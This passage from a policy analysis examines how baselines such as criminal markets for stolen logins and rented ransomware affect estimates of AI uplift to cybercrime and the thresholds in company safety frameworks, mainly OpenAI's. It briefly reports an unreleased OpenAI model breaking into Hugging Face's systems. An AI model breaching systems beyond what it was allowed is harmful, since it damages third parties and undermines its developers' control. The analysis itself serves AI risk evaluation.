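| OC3 ransomware (small and large companies) | A flaw in internet-facing software, then encryption and data theft | Implicit: many affiliates rented their ransomware |
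| OC4 sabotage (small and large infrastructure sites) | Moving from office computers to industrial systems | Implicit: past operations used existing state tools |
| OC5 espionage | Malware that changes its form, then data theft | Implicit: past operations used existing state tools |

The MITRE ATT&CK framework has a separate tactic, Resource Development, for building, buying or stealing what an attack needs. Murray and colleagues sometimes assume that this tactic always succeeds, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack. Difficulty in buying tools then lowers the number of attempts, while the quality of the tools affects the chance of success at other stages. This sensibly avoids counting the same difficulty twice, but because the purchase isn't shown separately, readers can't see how much of the baseline would change if a market closed.

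Another rule limits how much AI can add to tools that already work. To reduce the number of estimates, Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new values for factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%. In the worked example, bought access and rented ransomware each work 95% of the time, so both would stay fixed and only network intrusion could improve. The rule leaves out little here, since making both stages certain would raise the overall chance of success by 11%.

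### What the seven-of-nine result depends on

The result applies to the models of late 2025, the best of which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI system that could solve every task in both sets, and estimated significantly higher risks for it. Current models probably fall between the two cases, given how agents have since performed in RAND's and AISI's tests.

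The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where estimated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the ranges the simulated experts gave for the world with AI, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges can lower an average even when the best guess rises.

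An invented example shows how. For quantities such as damage, the simulation calculates the mean from a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline values for damage are a minimum of $0.2 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $10 million, which gives a mean of about $2.4 million. With AI, an estimator raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but gives limits of $0.5 million and $2 million. The modelled mean falls by about half, to $1.15 million, even though the estimator thought that AI would make the typical attack slightly worse.

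Murray and colleagues say that the same effects reduced some factors in the scenario with bought credentials. That weakens one of the most relevant results for a market baseline, the model's finding that AI didn't improve those attackers' chance of success. Bought credentials may already have worked well enough, or the simulated experts may have given narrower ranges. Separating the two explanations would require new estimates with comparable ranges.

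### Checking for double counting

An estimate of AI's effect can be distorted if the baseline includes attackers who buy access but the effect was measured only on people who don't. Suppose half of all attackers buy access and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half buy nothing and succeed 10% of the time. The historical average success rate would be 30%. Now suppose AI triples the success rate of those who buy nothing, to 30%, and doesn't change the rate for buyers. The average rises to 40%. An evaluator who took the threefold gain from a trial of people without purchased access and applied it to the historical average would estimate a success rate of 90%.

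That evaluator would be giving AI credit for help that buyers already had. Murray and colleagues reduce this danger by showing experts the baseline value before asking for a new estimate. One expert still seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. A better safeguard would be to tell experts what the attacker can buy and ask them to assume the same purchases with and without AI.

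The simulated experts may not have assumed this consistently. They cited attackers' lack of infrastructure as a reason AI would not greatly increase the number of attempts. Criminals can rent servers and botnets, so infrastructure should limit them only if it is expensive, scarce or risky to rent. If the estimators imagined attackers who had to build everything, they combined a historical baseline that included rentals with an AI estimate that left them out. That would make the estimated uplift in volume too low.

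Adding the estimates from the access broker model and the ransomware models together could also count the same attack twice. In principle they cover different attacks, because SaferAI's ransomware models start with a software flaw rather than stolen credentials. But many crime statistics don't separate ransomware attacks by how they began, so if the ransomware models' baseline number of attackers came from such statistics, it could include people who bought credentials.

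### Measuring changes in cost

Murray and colleagues estimate harm in dollars, while Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for the stages of an attack that AI could make much cheaper. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains. In each chain they looked for bottlenecks, stages that are hard for attackers to get past and so give defenders a better chance to stop them. They then wrote 50 test challenges covering different stages.

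The baseline for each stage is the time, effort and money it has traditionally taken human attackers. As a demanding example, Rodriguez and colleagues mention the months of expert research that can go into finding a zero-day. An attacker who can deal with a broker only has to pay the broker's price, so the baseline should use whichever is cheaper, doing the work or buying the result.

This choice can change which stage looks like the main bottleneck. The costs in the next table are invented and include the attacker's own time.

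| Stage | Doing it himself | Buying it | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $5,000 | $450 | $100 |
| Network intrusion | $4,000 | Nobody sells it | $400 |
| Payload | $10,000 | $300 | $200 |
| Cheapest whole attack | $19,000 | $4,750, doing the intrusion himself | $700 |

AI saves $18,300 for an attacker who would otherwise do everything himself, and more than half of that saving comes from the payload. It saves $4,050 for one who would otherwise buy what he can, of which $3,600 comes from network intrusion. Defenders using the first comparison would have reason to spend money on detecting new malware, while those using the second would have reason to spend it on detecting intruders who are already inside. Rodriguez and colleagues want their framework to help defenders set priorities, so leaving out the services attackers can buy could lead defenders to protect the wrong stage.

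They also say that their "basket" of attack chains should evolve. Attackers change their methods when relative costs change. If AI makes software flaws cheap to exploit, more attackers may use them instead of stolen logins, and an old basket would then give too much weight to logins. A basket built from attempts to use AI is also less representative of attackers who have had no reason to try it, including those whose bought tools already work well.

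### Predicting whether attackers will adopt AI

Cheaper attacks lead to more harm only if attackers change what they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore divide risk into how often attackers will use an AI capability and how much damage that use will cause. They say attackers may adopt a capability because it cuts the cost of existing operations, lets them reach many more victims, requires little skill, or evades defences at least as well as existing methods. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

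The market baseline fits this approach because attackers compare a new tool with what they use now. An AI model that writes phishing pages doesn't lower the skill barrier much if a $50 kit already includes them, but it may still cut costs for kit makers. An evaluator should therefore answer the four questions separately for the buyer and the seller.

The framework doesn't combine its answers into a number, and its answers about adoption give the wrong prediction for AI phishing emails, the example Lukošiūtė and Swanda use to illustrate it. The emails appear to satisfy all four conditions, yet the two sets of figures mentioned earlier showed no surge in phishing. It is plausible that writing the emails was never the bottleneck, but that explanation came only after the data were known. To predict adoption, the framework also needs something like the bottleneck analysis of Rodriguez and colleagues.

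Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged work inside a network more accurately. In early 2025, they thought AI could feasibly automate tasks like those in Conti's leaked manual, which included installing particular software and running commands. AISI's range results support that judgement about capability, but they don't show how many affiliates will use an agent for the work. That depends on whether the agent costs less than their own labour, gets caught less often, and works against companies that actively defend themselves.

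## The baselines written into company safety frameworks

AI companies have to decide, partly from test results like AISI's, whether a model is safe to release. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company must add safeguards. A threshold can be defined relative to what people could do without the model, or solely by what the model does.

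A model might help a novice break into a company, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. An experienced ransomware affiliate could already have run the same attack with rented software. Whether the model counts as dangerous can therefore depend on whether the baseline is what the novice could do without it or what experienced attackers could already do.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it.

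Before OpenAI sets thresholds for a type of capability, it decides whether to track that capability. One of its five conditions for tracking is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the outcome without frontier AI. A harm can still count as net new if existing tools could produce it, but not "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the five conditions.

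A 2021 baseline is pre-AI, since it predates ChatGPT, but criminal services such as Conti's were already well developed by then. "Existing tools and resources" could easily include these services, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts anything that people can only buy illegally.

The net-new condition applies to whole categories, and cybersecurity is already tracked, so OpenAI doesn't have to repeat the check for each new model. It rates individual models against thresholds that differ by category. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year and names no type of attacker. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably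 hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline either. A model can reach it by developing zero-day exploits without human help or, given only a general goal, by devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It divides cyber capabilities into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to publicly available resources, and also material technical help with an attack that uses known methods. Tier 2 covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and repeats most of the High threshold. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical.

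| Wording | Stated baseline | Attacker | Does the novice's attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net new (for whole categories) | Existing tools, for example those of 2021 | The one in the threat scenario | Depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome |
| High, biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A novice | Doesn't apply, but useful for comparison |
| High, cybersecurity | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Not specified | Yes if the model automates the attack, unclear if it only assists |
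| Critical, cybersecurity | None | None needed, because the model can act alone | No, if the methods are known |
| Tier 1, cyber | Publicly available resources, for part of the tier | Not specified | Yes if the model only assists |
| Tier 2, cyber | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Small organisations | Probably, if the model automates the attack |

### How the wording treats the novice

Whether an outcome meets the net-new condition depends on how the evaluator describes it. A ransomware attack on a company isn't new, because affiliates were already doing this in 2021, but an attack by somebody with no experience may be. The novice could have tried to join a ransomware service, but that did not make a successful attack realistic for everyone. Up to 59% of the LockBit affiliates in the UK police figures earned nothing, despite renting the same software as the others.

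A lower cost can also make an existing kind of attack count as new. In the last section's invented example, an attacker who buys what he can and does the intrusion himself spends $4,750, while one who uses AI spends $700. If "for that cost" means $700, the attack counts as new even for an experienced affiliate. But the harm must also be severe, and a single ransomware attack doesn't do enough damage to qualify. If each attack did $1 million of damage, it would take 200,000 of them to reach $200 billion.

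For the High cyber threshold, how a model helps matters more than whom it helps. If the model carries out a whole attack against a reasonably hardened company, it reaches High even though a ransomware affiliate could have done the same. If it only explains the steps and corrects a novice's mistakes, it hasn't automated the operation. It might still reach High by removing a bottleneck if, as Murphy and Stone argue, a shortage of skilled attackers limits cybercrime. It would not reach High if most novices fail because no ransomware operator will accept them.

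*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the High cyber threshold as vague because much depends on what counts as "automating". Which bottlenecks count as "existing" matters just as much. A stage of an attack is hardly a bottleneck if a broker sells a way past it for $439, so an evaluator could reasonably include criminal markets in the comparison. A model that only supplied cheap logins would then fall short of High. But the threshold doesn't specify a date for "existing", so if another company's model removed a bottleneck last year, an evaluator could say that it no longer exists and that a new model has nothing to remove.

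OpenAI's recent ratings suggest that it applies its thresholds to a model's capability itself, not just to what the model adds to existing ones. It rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If OpenAI measured only what a new model adds, Astra would have made it harder for GPT-6 Cyber to qualify.

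The answer for the novice is clearest at the Critical threshold. An affiliate's usual attack relies on known methods, so a model that can only reproduce it doesn't reach Critical. A model that finds zero-days in many well-defended systems does, even though governments can already buy zero-days from brokers. According to CNA, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The rating doesn't depend on what a broker would have charged for those exploits. But OpenAI's claim that the model helped doesn't show that it reaches Critical, because the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention.

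If OpenAI had used its biology wording for cyberattacks, the estimate of uplift would depend heavily on which tools the novice was assumed to have already. "Unlimited access" to the tools of 2021 could mean free use of ransomware that is normally rented and as many stolen logins as he wanted, with no operator to turn him away. The model's uplift would then be only what it added to these, mainly help inside the victim's network. An evaluator who took "tools" to mean legal software would estimate much higher uplift for the same model.

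Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) raises the same question by comparing a model's help with "publicly available research or tools". Conti's leaked manual and free exploit code are publicly available, but a LockBit account was not, at least in the ordinary sense, because buyers had to pay and the operator could refuse them. An evaluator using Amazon's wording could therefore leave out LockBit accounts and conclude that a model greatly helps a novice, even though the novice could have bought a similar service for $777.

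The novice is harder to place in OpenAI's legal tiers. Coaching a novice through a known attack fits Tier 1 well, since that tier includes material technical help with such attacks. But Tier 1 also includes models that are no more useful than a public manual, so a model that brings thousands of beginners into crime could share the lowest tier with one that adds nothing. If the model automates the attack, Tier 2 fits better, although one person is not an organisation. OpenAI lists "market analyses" among the evidence it may use to assess risk. These could include studies of criminal markets, but the document doesn't mention them.

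All of these comparisons assume the novice gets the model's full help. OpenAI runs its Preparedness tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, while in RAND's trial, models refused requests from half of the participants with AI. A company that uses both kinds of evidence has to avoid subtracting the effect of safeguards twice, once in the trial and again when it decides how much protection the model needs.

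### OpenAI's promised revision

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. This had become more urgent because early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress.

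The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of its research systems. It mentioned no change to the baselines and continued to use the old levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first model designated Critical, and the company rated GPT-6 Cyber two months later. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release. By early December it apparently had not published a replacement for the 2025 framework.

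OpenAI had planned a different order of events. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 it paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet new security requirements but continued some Astra training that did. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The thresholds therefore affected development, but OpenAI worked out many of the details after it suspected that a model had reached Critical.

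### Existing models as the baseline

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025, it compared them with models that were already available. People who download an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards or make it better at a harmful task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level in both areas. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what they could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

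The comparison with o3 measures capability. o3 is below High, so if a retrained gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it is presumably below High too. This doesn't show that releasing gpt-oss added no risk, because criminals could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could refuse their requests and close their accounts. The comparison with other open models is a better guide to added risk, since anybody could already download those. Neither comparison shows how gpt-oss would affect someone who could also buy stolen logins or rent ransomware.

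Critics of post-AI baselines object that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose companies release a model only if it raises the damage from cybercrime by less than 5% compared with the models already available. If ten models in a row each raise it by 3%, all ten pass, and damage ends up 34% higher than it was before the first release (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). With a pre-AI baseline, the 5% limit would apply to the total increase and would block the second release, because two increases of 3% come to 6.1%.

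The usual reply is that withholding a capability people already have prevents little harm. If 100 attackers would use a new model and 95 of them could do equally well with an open model, withholding the new one stops at most five attackers. It also denies the model to everyone who would use it for defence or ordinary work. Stopping the second release in the example would not undo the harm from the first.

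This reply is strongest when the alternative is an open model, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies. It is weaker when the alternative is a commercial service with safeguards. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, so a ransomware affiliate can't simply use it. Another company therefore could not fairly cite GPT-6 Cyber as proof that releasing an equally capable open model would give attackers nothing new. Some attackers might get around the restrictions, but the evaluator should count only the access they could realistically obtain.

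The reply also fails when several companies rely on it at once. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models and criminals can easily switch between them. Each company correctly finds that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, even though withdrawing both would stop most of the harm. A post-AI baseline suits a company that can decide only about its own model. A government that can set rules for every developer has more reason to look at the total increase since before modern AI, because it can affect that total.

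### Relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release

Some frameworks allow a company to reduce its protections when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced OpenAI's version of this rule. It changes how strong the safeguards have to be but leaves the thresholds alone, so a model rated High would still be rated High.

OpenAI may use the rule only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

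The argument for such a rule is also the argument for a post-AI baseline. If attackers already have an unprotected model that is just as good, OpenAI's safeguards inconvenience legitimate customers and stop few crimes. A security researcher whose requests OpenAI refuses may move to the competitor, which then gains customers because it was less careful.

The condition about staying more protective sets a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's block 60%. Under that condition alone, OpenAI could lower its rate to 61%. If another developer then released an open model with no working safeguards, almost any protection would meet the condition. The least careful developer could therefore set the standard for the others, even if each of them stays slightly more protective.

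A strict reading of the condition about overall risk would prevent most of this. OpenAI's model may be easier to use than the competitor's, or better at some stage of an attack, in which case relaxing its safeguards would still help attackers. To apply the condition well, OpenAI would have to know which attackers could switch models, what they would lose by switching, and what they could buy instead. It would also have to choose whether to compare the risk with the level before or after the competitor's release. The wording leaves this open, though OpenAI's reason for the rule, that a competitor could raise "the baseline risk", suggests the level after.

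Competitors' models can influence OpenAI's decision even without this rule. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether safeguards are good enough, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and at public evidence of how those companies protect them. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce how much this changed a recommendation. OpenAI uses a pre-AI baseline when deciding which capabilities to track and a post-AI baseline when deciding how much protection a model needs.

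### How much a 20% rise in cybercrime would cost

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year on the central estimate, $20 billion at the bottom of the interval and $200 billion at the top.

The same uncertainty affects thresholds stated in dollars. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at "hundreds of billions of dollars", which means at least $200 billion.

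| Existing yearly cost | Cost of a 20% rise | Rise needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 200% |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 40% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 20% |

On GovAI's central estimate, a model could add $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime and still fall short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. But if OpenAI lowered its dollar limit to $1 billion a year, a 0.2% rise in that cost would reach it, and almost any widely used model could plausibly have an effect that size.

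OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Ransomware could do great damage without reaching that level in any one attack. If AI led to 100,000 additional attacks that each cost $1 million, the total would be $100 billion, but each attack would cost only a thousandth of the threshold. OpenAI's definition lists single incidents above the threshold as one example of severe harm, so it doesn't clearly exclude a large number of smaller ones, but a company that tests only for a single disaster could still miss them.

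A 20% rise might also go unnoticed. The worldwide total is uncertain by a factor of ten, so nobody can measure such a rise by comparing one year's total with the next. Counting the same things in the same way each year would work better, because a consistent count can show a trend even if it misses many crimes. But the available counts disagree. The ransom payments that Chainalysis traced fell slightly in 2025, while the number of victims that ransomware groups claimed grew fast.

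Even a visible rise in the cost of crime wouldn't show that a model caused it, because costs also change when police close a forum, a new flaw affects thousands of companies, or victims become less willing to pay. If the annual change normally ranges from a 10% fall to a 30% rise, a 20% rise looks ordinary. A company that waits for proof of harm from crime statistics could therefore wait for years, giving criminals plenty of time to use its model. If the model's weights were open, the company couldn't withdraw it.

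### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Because companies can't wait for proof, some risk researchers propose thresholds based on forecasts. A probabilistic threshold sets a limit on the chance of a given amount of harm. For cyberattacks it could take this form:

Require stronger safeguards if P(harm with the model − harm in the baseline ≥ $100 billion a year) > 10%

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, and that its tiers incorporate risk estimates. But the published descriptions of the three tiers contain no probabilities or amounts of damage, so outsiders can't check whether a model exceeded a limit. SaferAI's simulations are one way to produce such numbers.

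Forecasters who use probabilities still have to choose a baseline. The next table uses invented figures for two estimates of yearly damage. The first is how much a model adds compared with the other available models, and the second is how much all AI models together, including this one, add compared with a world without them.

| Comparison | Small increase | Medium increase | Large increase | Chance of at least $100 billion |
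|---|---|---|---|---|
| With other available models | 70% chance of $5 billion | 25% chance of $40 billion | 5% chance of $200 billion | 5% |
| With a world without modern AI | 40% chance of $20 billion | 35% chance of $80 billion | 25% chance of $250 billion | 25% |

Under a 10% limit, the model needs stronger safeguards in the second comparison but not the first. The expected increase in the first row is $23.5 billion (0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 200), and $10 billion of that comes from the unlikely $200 billion increase. A company that looks only at the most likely outcome, $5 billion, would leave out most of the expected harm.

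The probability also depends on how uncertain forecasters are about the current cost of cybercrime. Suppose they are certain that a model will raise that cost by 20%. If they think there is a 50% chance that the current cost is above $500 billion, there is a 50% chance that the increase exceeds $100 billion. A 10% increase would exceed $100 billion only if cybercrime already costs more than $1 trillion. If GovAI's interval leaves equal probability above and below it, the chance of that is 5%. Better crime data could therefore move an unchanged model across the limit.

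Forecasts of this kind are too uncertain to be the basis for every release decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using limits on risk mainly to set capability thresholds, and relying on those for most decisions. A company could agree that a 10% chance of $100 billion in additional damage is too high. It could then ask experts how well a model would have to perform when attacking a realistic network, starting from a login bought for a few hundred dollars, before the risk reached that level. Its testers would only have to measure whether the model performs that well. The experts would have to repeat their estimate when the price of logins, the quality of rented ransomware or the availability of other AI models changes.
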